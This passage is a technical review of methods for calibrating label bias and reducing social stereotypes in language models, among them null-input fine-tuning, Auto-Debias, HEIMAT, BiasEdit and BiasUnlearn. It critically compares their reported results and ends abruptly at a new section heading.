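The zero-shot results may overstate how well the method would work on a new task, because He and colleagues studied the stopping rule on the same test sets they used to report those results. They measured accuracy on the full test sets after each batch, at several learning rates. The overstatement may be small, since they used one rule and one learning rate for all eight tasks, and the settings also worked for two other models, though those models were tested on the same eight tasks. A clean test would fix the rule first and then apply it to new datasets.

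### What the 2024 experiments found

The eight tasks cover news topics, question types, subjective and objective sentences, film reviews, and attitudes towards products, restaurants and the subjects of tweets. The table gives RoBERTa-large's average scores, which combine accuracy on five tasks with a weighted F1 on the other three. Prompt-based fine-tuning trains all the model's weights on labelled examples written in the prompt format, here 16 per class.

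| Use of the model | No correction | Output correction | Null-input fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 44.3 | 51.1 | 54.0 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 55.5 | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 77.1 | 74.8 | 79.3 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning, with solved examples in the prompt | 78.1 | 75.1 | 80.0 |

The zero-shot gain of almost 10 points depends heavily on the tweets, where the score rose from 19.7 to 51.7. The gain averaged 6.5 points on the other seven tasks. The lead over output correction was about 8 points on the tweets and on DBPedia (a set of descriptions of companies, artists, buildings and natural features), but averaged only 1.2 points on the other six tasks. On Subj, the task of separating subjective from objective sentences, output correction scored higher, 64.0% to 62.7%.

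After prompt-based fine-tuning, correcting the model's outputs made it perform worse than leaving them uncorrected. He et al. suggest that a correction at the output cannot adapt to the changes fine-tuning makes inside the model. A simpler explanation is that training on equal numbers of examples from each class had already evened out the model's preferences, so the correction overshot. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

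Null-input fine-tuning happens before the labelled training, so it changes the model's starting point. The benefit was largest when labelled examples were scarce. On four tasks, it raised average accuracy after prompt-based fine-tuning by about 8 points with two examples per class, 3 points with four, 1 point with eight and almost 2 points with 16. Several of the gains at 16 examples were smaller than the variation between runs. On film reviews, for instance, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 49.9%, with standard deviations of 4.6 and 2.7 points.

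Random noise in the weights explains little of the gain from null-input fine-tuning. NoisyTune, an earlier method, adds such noise to a model before fine-tuning it. In the third setting in the table, it reached 77.6, against 77.1 without the noise and 79.3 with null-input fine-tuning. A stricter control would make the same single update on the same null inputs but aim for an uneven split, to test whether the neutral target itself matters.

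Training the whole model on null inputs worked no better than training the offsets. In the zero-shot setting, the full update averaged 51.9 and the offset-only update 54.0, though more than half of this difference came from Subj. After prompt-based fine-tuning, both averaged 79.3.

The offset-only update also did less damage to the model's general ability to predict words. He and colleagues measured this with pseudo-perplexity, a score that is computed by masking each word of a text in turn and that rises as the model's predictions get worse. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the original model scored 6.189. After offset-only calibration, it scored between 6.158 and 6.244, depending on the task, a change of less than 1%. After full updates, it scored up to 6.393.

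They also calibrated the model for one task and tested it on the others. Performance on the other tasks fell by at most 2%, and it rose when both tasks were about sentiment and shared label words, so part of the correction seems to apply to the label words themselves. For the three tasks about attitudes towards a particular thing, calibrating with the task's own words worked best. Those tasks share a template and label words, so this is reasonable evidence that the method also reduces association bias.

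Tests on other models gave similar gains:

| Model | Parameters | Zero-shot, before and after | Two labelled examples per class, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 38.5, 45.7 | 53.4, 58.6 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 44.0, 50.6 | 54.6, 62.0 |

Llama-2 has no offset parameters, so He and colleagues had to update the whole model. The gain is therefore good evidence for the loss function, but not for training offsets alone. They also did not compare their method with output correction on either model, so the evidence that it beats simpler methods comes only from RoBERTa. The ranking was the same on the smaller RoBERTa-base, with zero-shot averages of 44.6 without correction, 48.0 with output correction and 51.8 with null-input fine-tuning. On DBPedia, however, null-input fine-tuning lowered RoBERTa-base's accuracy from 57.2% to 54.9%.

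The method helped little where the model could barely do the task. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, calibration raised RoBERTa-large's zero-shot accuracy from 32.7% to 37.7%. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Prompt-based fine-tuning without calibration reached 67.9% because it taught the model something about the task.

### Is the bias gone?

He and colleagues describe their method as calibrating a model's "intrinsic bias", but they still measured some of that bias after calibration. They averaged the label probabilities over null inputs and computed the variance across labels, which is zero when all labels have the same average probability.

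| Task | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| DBPedia | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| Types of question | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Subj | 0.195 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews | 0.011 | 0.011 |

For the two labels of Subj, a variance of 0.195 corresponds to an average split of about 94% to 6%, and 0.112 to about 83% to 17%. (These figures assume that the variance divides by the number of labels. If it divides by one less than that number, the splits are about 81% to 19% and 74% to 26%.) The calibrated model still gives one label a much higher probability when the input carries no information. This imbalance remains because training stops early. Further training would even out the probabilities but make the model's predictions less useful.

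On film reviews, the variance did not change, yet zero-shot accuracy rose from 31.5% to 37.5%. The outputs on individual null inputs may have become more even without changing the average, or the update may have helped in some other way. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that label bias fell by a similar amount. Comparing how often the model predicted each label on real texts with the label's true frequency would have been more informative, but He and colleagues report only accuracy and F1 on those texts.

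In a two-dimensional plot of RoBERTa-large's internal representations, the two classes in Subj overlapped almost completely before calibration and were easier to tell apart afterwards. If this separation is real, the update did more than move the cut-off between the classes. But reducing representations with many dimensions to two can distort distances, and output correction got higher accuracy on this task without changing any representation.

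The comparison with output correction is also flawed because the two methods differ in their source of neutral text as well as in whether they change the weights. He and colleagues used hand-written phrases about each task's subject for the output-correction baseline, but filtered null inputs for their own method. A fairer baseline would subtract the model's average output on the same null inputs. A 2026 experiment in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* used a null prompt in this way, with no training, and repaired exactly the same collapsed conditions as contextual calibration.

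The neutral target also applies only to the chosen label words, not to the rest of the vocabulary. If the label words are "terrible" and "great", training can make these two equally probable and still leave "excellent" more probable than "awful". Changing the label words may therefore require calibrating again. Tests with new label words would show how far the correction extends beyond the chosen ones.

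None of the experiments measured social bias. He et al. distinguish their aim from social fairness and mention social bias only as something their method might inspire others to study. Their null inputs are not designed to compare social groups, so the loss does not penalize treating groups differently.

### The same idea in an image model

A closely related loss appears in work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* that the template, "a photo of a", matches some pictures better than others and that this affects accuracy. They asked GPT-4 for 100 words or phrases that express emptiness, kept 25, and used them to build prompts such as "a photo of nothing". Their loss trains CLIP to match each of these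 prompts equally well with every image in a batch.

Mathematically, this loss is the first term of the RoBERTa loss plus a constant, but the even split is across images instead of labels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also keep the loss while they train CLIP on labelled images, whereas the RoBERTa method drops its loss at that stage.

On a set of satellite images with one labelled example per class, LoRA alone, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, reached 72.3% accuracy. Calibrating first raised this to 74.2%, and also keeping the calibration loss during the labelled training raised it to 78.4%. With four examples per class, keeping the loss made almost no difference (87.9% without it and 87.6% with it). Averaged over 11 image datasets, the full method beat LoRA alone by 1.1 to 1.7 points.

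Calibration on empty prompts again removed only part of the bias. On the satellite images, the correlation between accuracy and how well an image matched the template fell from 0.85 to 0.38 before any labelled training. These results support the general idea in a different kind of model, but they do not replicate the language-model experiments.

### Balancing labels without making them all alike

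Early stopping is a crude way to keep a model from giving every text the same probabilities. With labelled data, the loss can reward the model for telling classes apart. In *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT*, Zhao, Yang and Chen (2025) developed such a method for tasks with many similar labels, such as 28 emotions. They found that models gave higher logits to common label words such as "anger" than to rarer ones such as "pessimism", which is ordinary label bias. For some labels, such as "trust", the models also gave almost the same logit whether or not the label applied, and no reference point can correct this.

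For each label in a batch, the method computes the average logit on texts that have the label, $H^{+}$, and on texts that do not, $H^{-}$. It adds two terms to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \|H^{+} - m^{+}\|_2 + \|H^{-} - m^{-}\|_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = -\|H^{+} - H^{-}\|_2$$

Here $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are lists with one entry per label, and $m^{+}$ and $m^{-}$ are their averages. The first term pulls the labels towards a common level, and the second rewards a gap between texts with and without each label.

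Suppose "anger" averages 6 on angry texts and 2 on others, while "trust" averages 3 and 2.5. The gaps are 4 and 0.5. The separation term pushes each gap wider in proportion to its current size, so on its own it would push "anger" eight times as hard as "trust", even though the gap for "trust" is the one that needs widening. The balance term counteracts this. If it fully balanced the two labels, both would average 4.5 on texts that have them and 2.25 on texts that do not, so the gap for "trust" would grow from 0.5 to 2.25. But four equal averages would satisfy the balance term just as well.

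In an experiment with Gemma2-2B, a left-to-right model, balancing alone sharply lowered F1 on one of two tasks. On the task with 28 emotions, F1 was 49.9 with neither term and 37.8 with only the balance term. It was 54.6 with only the separation term and 56.2 with the full method. On a second task with 11 emotions, balancing alone made little difference, at 68.3 against 67.6 with neither term. The drop on the first task resembles the effect of training too long on null inputs, since making labels more alike helps only if the model keeps the differences between texts.

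Zhao, Yang and Chen train less than 1% of the model's parameters, mainly two matrices in one intermediate layer. To choose the layer, they run the model on a text followed by its correct label, then on the same text followed by the most probable wrong label. They copy part of one layer's activity from the second run into the first and pick the layer where this changes the final output most. For the 11 emotions, they chose layer 15 of 26 in all five repetitions. Because the two runs contain different label words, the test shows where the model carries information about the label, which is not necessarily where its bias begins.

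The table gives weighted F1 scores for Gemma2-2B with task instructions in the prompt. The trained versions used at most 1,000 labelled texts per task.

| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Balance and separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 emotions in tweets | 59.3 | 42.4 | 74.0 | 71.4 | 75.9 |
| 28 emotions | 28.0 | 12.1 | 50.1 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| 32 emotions in dialogues | 30.1 | 14.0 | 51.4 | 59.0 | 57.3 |
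| Types of hate speech | 53.9 | 8.4 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 65.7 |
| Film reviews, 5 ratings | 38.4 | 38.3 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 55.7 |
| Average | 41.9 | 23.0 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 62.1 |

Much of the new method's lead over LoRA and full fine-tuning comes from the hate speech task, where the classes are very unequal in size. Those two methods scored between 13 and 16 on this task with all five models, which suggests that they taught the models to give nearly every text the same label. Without this task, the averages are 57.6 for LoRA, 57.2 for full fine-tuning and 61.3 for the new method. The new method beat the untrained model in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. The exception was Mistral-7B on hate speech, where F1 fell from 63.1 to 55.7.

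The method also preserved general language ability better than the alternatives. Training on the 11 emotions changed perplexity on WikiText-2 by less than 2% for four of the five models. For Gemma2-2B, perplexity rose noticeably, from 18.8 to 21.9, but LoRA raised it to 35.7.

The two ways of training a language model differ in most respects:

| | Null-input fine-tuning | Balance and separation |
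|---|---|---|
| Training texts | Null inputs; labels are optional | Up to 1,000 labelled texts per task |
| Trained parameters | Offsets throughout the model, under 0.1% | Mainly two matrices in one layer, under 1% |
| What training evens out | Label probabilities on null inputs | Average label logits on real texts |
| What keeps texts distinguishable | Early stopping | The separation term and the usual training loss |

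Zhao, Yang and Chen did not test null-input fine-tuning, and the difference in training data would make a direct comparison hard to interpret. Null-input fine-tuning is still useful when there are no labels. With several hundred labelled texts, a loss that also trains the model on the task is the more natural choice, because it can correct errors not caused by a general preference for one label.

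Zhao, Yang and Chen also trained Gemma2-2B on 10% of the questions in four categories of BBQ, the benchmark of questions about social groups, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on questions about gender rose from 65.6% to 99.6%, compared with 99.5% for LoRA. These results are weak evidence about social bias. BBQ generates many questions from each template, so the model could have learned from the training questions when the expected answer is "unknown". They report accuracy but no bias score, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors follow stereotypes. Neither of their added terms compares how the model treats different groups.

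## Fine-tuning a model to treat social groups alike

Null-input fine-tuning scores one prompt at a time, so its loss cannot measure whether a model predicts different jobs for men and women. To measure this, researchers take a prompt such as "The man had a job as ___", copy it with "woman" in place of "man", and run the model on both. The loss measures how far the two sets of predictions differ, and fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the difference. Researchers don't have to specify the right prediction, because the loss depends only on how closely the predictions for the two groups match.

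### Making "he" and "she" equally probable

An early version of this idea compares group words within a single text. Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, trained a small recurrent language model on about 8 million tokens of *Daily Mail* articles. At each position $t$ in the text, they added a penalty to the usual training loss:

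$$L^{B}(t) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left|\log\frac{P_t(f_i)}{P_t(m_i)}\right|$$

Here $f_i$ and $m_i$ are the female and male words of pair $i$, and $G$ is the number of pairs. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.04 and "she" 0.01, the pair contributes $\log 4 = 1.39$. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty matters relative to predicting the next word correctly. The penalty brings the probabilities of "actor" and "actress" closer together but doesn't directly affect how probable acting is compared with other jobs.

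Without the penalty, one word of a pair was typically about four times as probable as the other after an opening such as "The doctor is a" (an average log-ratio of 1.447). With $\lambda = 1$, the average fell to 0.000. The effect of a gendered word on the probability of an occupation also fell by more than 98%, although the penalty does not target it directly. Perplexity got slightly worse, rising from 117.8 to 121.0.

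The model's generated text changed less. Qian and colleagues counted how often each neutral word appeared near male and near female words, then averaged the absolute log-ratios. The average fell from 0.531 to 0.218. Some of what remains is probably due to chance, because random differences don't cancel out when their absolute values are averaged. A word that appears 100 times near gendered words, with each gender equally likely, would still score about 0.16 on average.

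Counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps the gendered words in a copy of every training article, did slightly better on the generated text (0.208) but left the log-ratio after occupations at 0.703. Combining the swapped articles with the penalty brought this log-ratio to zero and left perplexity almost unchanged, at 118.0. An older penalty, from *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (Bordia and Bowman, 2019), acts on the word embeddings instead of the output. In the comparison by Qian and colleagues, it raised the log-ratio after occupations to 1.861. Bordia and Bowman had found that weighting their penalty too heavily made the model unstable.

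Penalizing every position is a weakness because the text has often already settled the gender. After "My grandmother said that", "she" should be far more probable than "he", but the penalty pushes their probabilities together. For future work, Qian and colleagues propose a version that takes context into account. They also note that the method depends on a fixed list of word pairs, so it cannot handle words such as "pregnant", which have a gender association but no counterpart.

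### Comparing predictions across groups

Swapping the group word in the prompt and comparing what the model predicts elsewhere avoids the grandmother problem. The usual measure of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. For predictions $p_1, \dots, p_m$ about $m$ groups, with average $\bar{p}$,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_1, \dots, p_m) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}).$$

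Suppose the model can fill the blank with "manager" or "receptionist". It gives them 0.7 and 0.3 for the man, and 0.3 and 0.7 for the woman. The average prediction is 0.5 and 0.5, and each group's prediction lies equally far from it:

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.082.$$

The divergence is therefore 0.082. If the model gives "manager" 0.9 and "receptionist" 0.1 for both people, the divergence is zero. Training towards equal label probabilities would treat these cases very differently, as shown in the last column, which gives the average divergence of the two predictions from an even split. He and colleagues used this measure for null inputs.

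| Prediction for the man | Prediction for the woman | JS divergence | Divergence from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

An even-split loss would penalize the second row most, where the model treats the two people identically. The JS loss would not penalize that row, which makes sense for occupations because some jobs are more common than others. But the JS loss does not determine where the predictions should meet, so in the first row both could end up at the man's prediction, the woman's or anywhere else. A model that ignored group words would also have a JS loss of zero.

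### Searching for the prompts that expose most bias

People who write prompts by hand can test only the stereotypes they think of. Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022), in *Auto-Debias*, let a search find the prompts instead. Each prompt consists of a group word, up to five other words and a blank. The search works as follows:

1. It tries each of the 5,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia between the group word and the blank.
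2. For each candidate, it computes the JS divergence between the model's predictions after "he" and after "she", and does the same for other pairs. It considers only words on a list of stereotypes, such as "manager" and "receptionist".
3. It keeps the 100 candidates with the largest divergence, adds every possible next word to each, and repeats until the prompts have five added words.

The search, which maximizes the disagreement between groups, produces 500 prompts. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these prompts for one pass to minimize that disagreement, using the same divergence as the loss.

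Most of the prompts are ungrammatical. Those for BERT put phrases like "professional domestic" and "united former inside" between the group word and the blank. The prompts expose large differences, but it is an open question how well a correction learned on such strings carries over to sentences that people write.

Guo and colleagues tested this partly with the gender items of CrowS-Pairs. BERT's score fell from 57.6 to 54.9, RoBERTa's from 55.0 to 49.8 and ALBERT's from 56.9 to 47.9. They describe the ALBERT result as over-correction, an early case in social debiasing. But CrowS-Pairs has only 262 gender items, so a model choosing at random would score between about 44 and 56 in 95% of cases. All three final scores fall in that range.

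On SEAT, which adapts the word-embedding association test to sentences, the average size of the gender association fell from 0.35 to 0.14 for BERT and from 0.67 to 0.20 for RoBERTa. BERT's average racial association fell less, from 0.23 to 0.18, and on one of the five racial tests the association reversed direction and became stronger, going from −0.10 to 0.25.

Performance on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, mostly stayed within 0.02 of the original. The largest drops were from 0.52 to 0.46 for RoBERTa in judging whether sentences are grammatical and from 0.55 to 0.47 for ALBERT on a small pronoun task. Guo and colleagues also observed that more training steps and more prompts could bring the SEAT score very close to zero, but this weakened the model's language ability.

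*General Phrase Debiaser* (2023) extends the search and loss of Auto-Debias from single words to phrases, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) still uses Auto-Debias as a baseline.

### HEIMAT and the problem of overshoot

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) introduces HEIMAT, which replaces the word strings with ordinary sentences and removes the need for a fixed list of groups. DeepSeek, a large language model, writes the sentences from six templates. One describes a person who has driven long-haul trucks for twenty years and ends by asking how people describe this person's gender. The model being debiased fills in the blank in each sentence, and its five most probable words show which groups it associates with the description. Further prompts, such as "The opposite word to ___ is ___", collect related groups. The method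 then puts each group word into the sentence, moves the blank to the description, and minimizes the JS divergence between the resulting predictions.

Training on 20,000 prompts about gender and race took half an hour, compared with 20 hours for Auto-Debias on the same hardware. The table shows scores on the full CrowS-Pairs dataset.

| Model | Before | After | Distance from 50, before and after |
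|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.48 | 51.86 | 10.48, 1.86 |
| ALBERT | 56.76 | 55.56 | 6.76, 5.56 |
| TinyBERT | 58.16 | 46.22 | 8.16, 3.78 |

TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, overshot the neutral score of 50. Its new score is below the range that chance would usually produce on the full set, so the reversal is probably real. Lan and colleagues regard it as expected and still beneficial because the new score is closer to 50. That is a fair description of the average, but the model now prefers the sentence that goes against the stereotype more often than the stereotypical one, which is also a systematic preference.

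Overshoot probably happens because training prompts and test sentences need corrections of different sizes. The loss itself does not favor overshoot, since it is lowest when the predictions are equal. But suppose a stereotype raises the log-probability of a completion by 2 on the training prompts and by 0.5 on the test sentences. An update that lowers both by 2 makes the training prompts neutral and leaves the test sentences at −1.5. Auto-Debias trains on the prompts with the largest differences, which makes this mismatch more likely.

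The number of training prompts also matters. BERT's score fell from 57.63 with 5,000 prompts to 57.03 with 10,000, 54.25 with 15,000 and 51.86 with 20,000. It was still falling at the largest number tested, so nothing suggests that it would have settled at 50 with more prompts.

BERT's final score also averages very uneven category scores. Gender reached exactly 50.00 and race 47.48. Among the categories that the training did not target, religion fell from 71.4 to 43.8, age rose from 55.2 to 63.2, and nationality stayed high at 64.2. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the religion and age categories have only 105 and 87 pairs. The overall score of CamemBERT, a French model, also hid uneven results. It fell from 57.36 to 50.69, but the score for race, which the training did target, fell from 53.0 to 41.7.

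HEIMAT had little effect on GLUE averages. BERT's average went from 79.24 to 79.09 and GPT-2's from 73.21 to 72.68. ALBERT's rose from 78.42 to 79.67, but it would have fallen slightly without a 14-point gain on the same small pronoun task.

A model should expect Christians to be in a church more often than members of other religions, but the loss penalizes this difference in the same way as a demeaning stereotype. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that every method of this kind has this limitation, and they leave open how to distinguish such differences from stereotypes.

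### BiasEdit: equalizing stereotypes and their opposites

BiasEdit, from Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, keeps the group fixed and varies the description. It uses the three versions of each StereoSet sentence. The debiasing loss pulls the probabilities of the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions together:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{stereo}}) \,\|\, P_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{anti}})\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{anti}}) \,\|\, P_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{stereo}})\big)$$

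A retention loss keeps the probability of the unrelated sentence where it was before the edit:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{unrelated}}) \,\|\, P_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{unrelated}})\big)$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_d + \lambda\mathcal{L}_r$. BiasEdit uses it to train small editor networks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would use its gradient to update the language model directly. The editors take the gradient of the debiasing loss for a layer and produce a change to that layer's weights. The language model stays frozen while the editors learn, and the finished edit changes only one layer inside each of a few blocks. Editing blocks near the output harmed language ability less than editing blocks near the input.

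The loss compares stereotypes with anti-stereotypes, so it trains the model almost directly toward a stereotype score of 50. Blodgett and colleagues' objections to that target therefore apply to the training as well as the test.

Xu and colleagues trained the editors on one part of StereoSet and tested them on another with different completion words. The table shows stereotype scores before and after editing, and the range of changes in the language-modelling score.

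| Model | Gender | Race | Religion | Change in language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6, 49.4 | 61.6, 56.3 | 62.6, 53.6 | −1.9 to −8.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.3, 48.6 | 64.2, 55.9 | 62.4, 47.4 | −4.4 to −5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2, 46.2 | 65.0, 51.5 | 56.1, 50.4 | 0.0 to −8.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 72.3, 49.2 | 65.0, 53.5 | 60.9, 51.1 | −10.0 to −13.4 |

The stereotype scores improved greatly, but these are the best results from several choices of layers and may be somewhat optimistic. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language modelling as small to none, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for Llama3-8B. That model's language-modelling score on the gender items fell from 95.8 to 82.4. Guessing would score 50, so the edit removed almost 30% of the model's lead over guessing.

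Without the retention loss, the drop was much larger. GPT-2 medium lost 52 to 62 points, which means it usually gave the nonsense a higher probability. Performance on other tasks fell less. Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short texts, and by less than two points on two other tests. The smaller models' accuracy changed little.

A further test replaced the completion words with synonyms. The unedited models scored between 45 and 53 on gender in this test, so the synonyms alone removed most of the measured gender stereotype. Editing then moved Mistral-7B further from neutral, from 48.2 to 58.2 on gender and from 53.5 to 58.2 on religion. It improved the race scores of all four models. The results therefore only partly support the claim that the edit generalizes to words with similar meanings.

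### BiasUnlearn: guarding against reversed bias

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, treat stereotypes as something for the model to forget. Their method, BiasUnlearn, combines three losses. The first lowers the probability of stereotypical sentences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

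Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The push on the log-probability weakens as the sentence becomes less probable. With $\beta = 1$, it falls from 1 to about 0.18 once the sentence is a tenth as probable as before. Maximizing the usual training loss on stereotypes can wreck a model because the push would not weaken in this way. The second loss trains the model normally on anti-stereotypical sentences, and the third keeps its predictions on unrelated text close to the original.

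An equalizing loss is lowest when the two sides match, but the first two losses here both favour the anti-stereotype, even past the point of equality. Liu and colleagues add two safeguards against overshooting. They mix a few anti-stereotypical sentences into the set that the model should forget, which slows the shift. They also check the stereotype score for each kind of bias during training. If a score falls below 50, they swap the two sets, and the model is trained to forget anti-stereotypes and retain stereotypes until the score recovers. This controls the average well, but it teaches the model some stereotypes again, and individual items can still end up far from neutral on opposite sides.

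The training and test items again came from StereoSet. The table gives overall stereotype scores, with the change in the language-modelling score in parentheses. Liu and colleagues ran BiasEdit themselves using its published code.

| Model | No correction | BiasEdit | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 62.7 | 53.9 (−2.6) | 50.8 (−0.2) |
| GPT-2 large | 64.3 | 54.2 (−3.1) | 50.6 (−0.3) |
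| Mistral-7B | 65.2 | 45.9 (−13.6) | 49.9 (−1.4) |
| Llama3-8B | 67.7 | 45.2 (−26.1) | 51.7 (−0.4) |

BiasUnlearn came closer to 50 on every model and damaged the models much less, but the size of its lead is less certain. In the rerun, Llama3-8B lost about twice as many points with BiasEdit as Xu and colleagues had reported. The rerun also covered stereotypes about professions, which may explain part of the difference, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

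Results on CrowS-Pairs are more persuasive because BiasUnlearn did not train on it. Before BiasUnlearn, the four models scored between 54.7 and 74.3 for gender, race and religion. Afterwards, all twelve scores were within three points of 50.

Removing any of three parts of the method lowered the language-modelling score of GPT-2 large. After 1,000 training steps, the full method had a stereotype score of 53.7 and a language-modelling score of 93.0. Without the anti-stereotypical sentences in the forget set, the scores were 44.7 and 86.8. Without the loss on unrelated text, they were 43.1 and 88.2. Without the normal training on anti-stereotypes, the language-modelling score fell to 57.7, close to the score from guessing.

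Liu and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer in each pair. The stereotype score kept falling during training and went below 50 unless they stopped at the right moment. Plain fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences rarely brought the score down to 50.

BiasUnlearn stores its changes in separate LoRA matrices, so the researchers could train them on a base model and then load them into its instruction-following version. This lowered the stereotype scores of the instruction-following versions from 65.2 to 53.6 for Mistral-7B and from 66.0 to 50.8 for Llama3-8B. Their conversation scores, as rated by another model, changed by less than 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that models acquire these stereotypes in pretraining and keep them through later fine-tuning.

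### Equalizing group words in diffusion models

In October 2026, Saito and colleagues applied equalizing losses to diffusion language models. They trained and tested the models on questions from an open-ended version of BBQ. In one ambiguous question, a grandson and his grandfather were trying to book a cab with a phone, and the model has to answer who was uncomfortable using it. The correct answer is that it is impossible to tell.

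They returned to the approach of Qian and colleagues and compared group words within one context. Let $\ell(g)$ be the log-probability of group word $g$ at a masked position, $r$ the words' probabilities rescaled to add up to one, and $u$ an even split. The three fairness terms are

$$V_{\text{ratio}} = |\ell(g_1) - \ell(g_2)|, \qquad V_{\text{JS}} = \mathrm{JS}(r, u), \qquad V_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\big(\ell(g) - \bar{\ell}\,\big)^2.$$

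If the model gives two words probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, the terms are 1.10, 0.034 and 0.30. The JS term is so much smaller that Saito and colleagues gave it a weight of 30 and the others a weight of 1. All three terms train the model to give the group words equal probability, while the JS loss in Auto-Debias and HEIMAT only trains it to make the same prediction after each group. Equal probability is reasonable here because Saito and colleagues applied the terms only to ambiguous questions, where the text favours neither person.

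They added each term to two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the correct answers. Self-distillation, without using correct answers, trains the model to match early in the process the predictions that the original model makes later, when more of the text is in place. The table shows LLaDA's bias score on ambiguous questions, averaged over 11 social categories. Before this training, the model scored 0.171.

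| Added term | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.108 |
| Log-ratio | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Variance | 0.001 | 0.054 |

Supervised fine-tuning without any fairness term already removed more than four fifths of the measured bias, so the self-distillation column is a better test of the fairness terms. The JS term made a large difference there.

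The log-ratio term may have done poorly mainly because it applied only to the two people in each question, rather than because of its formula. The other terms also covered 159 groups of words from an automatically built list. In a shorter run with the variance term, using only the two people lowered the bias score on all ambiguous questions from 0.072 to 0.062, and adding the list lowered it to 0.024. The list worked despite some strange groupings, such as "plumber" with "gay" and "queer".

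The training and test questions came from the same benchmark. No question appeared in both sets of 10,000, but the sets almost certainly share many templates, so the model could have learned from them when to answer "can't be determined". After supervised fine-tuning with the JS term, LLaDA answered 99.9% of ambiguous questions correctly, so almost none of its answers to them could have been biased. Its accuracy on questions with enough information also rose, from 94.2% to 99.0%, so it was not simply answering "can't be determined" every time. A test on a different benchmark would show whether the model stereotypes less in general.

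The fairness terms also equalized the group words less than the bias scores suggest. Saito and colleagues measured how unevenly the model spread its probability within each group of words, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (all the probability on one word). In the shorter run with the variance term, unevenness fell only from 0.886 to 0.674, while the total probability of the group words fell by more than 40%. They measured this only for words on the training list.

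The effect on other abilities depended on the kind of training and the model. Supervised fine-tuning with the JS term changed LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 75.4% to 75.6%. Its score for following instructions did not change significantly, and its score for general knowledge rose. Self-distillation lowered its maths accuracy to 71.8% without the JS term and 70.8% with it. Supervised fine-tuning with the JS term also lowered the score for following instructions of Dream, another diffusion model, from 67.9% to 63.1%.

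The bias scores in the table come from LLaDA's default settings, and they still varied with the settings after training. Saito and colleagues repeated the tests across their 24 combinations of settings. The untrained model's overall score on ambiguous questions ranged from 0.095 to 0.153. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the range was wider, from 0.006 to 0.169. At one of the fastest settings, the fine-tuned model was more biased than the untrained one (0.169 against 0.130), and 41% of its answers did not follow the required format.

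Adding the JS term narrowed LLaDA's range to between −0.042 and 0.037, which includes mild overshoot. In LLaDA-1.5, a later version, scores after supervised fine-tuning ranged from 0.009 to 0.066 without the term and more widely, from 0.005 to 0.103, with it.

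## Whether debiasing removes stereotypes or moves them

A stereotype score near 50 does not show whether the associations behind the original score are gone. A different test or further training may reveal them, and the update may have changed stereotypes it did not target.

### Gender in debiased word vectors

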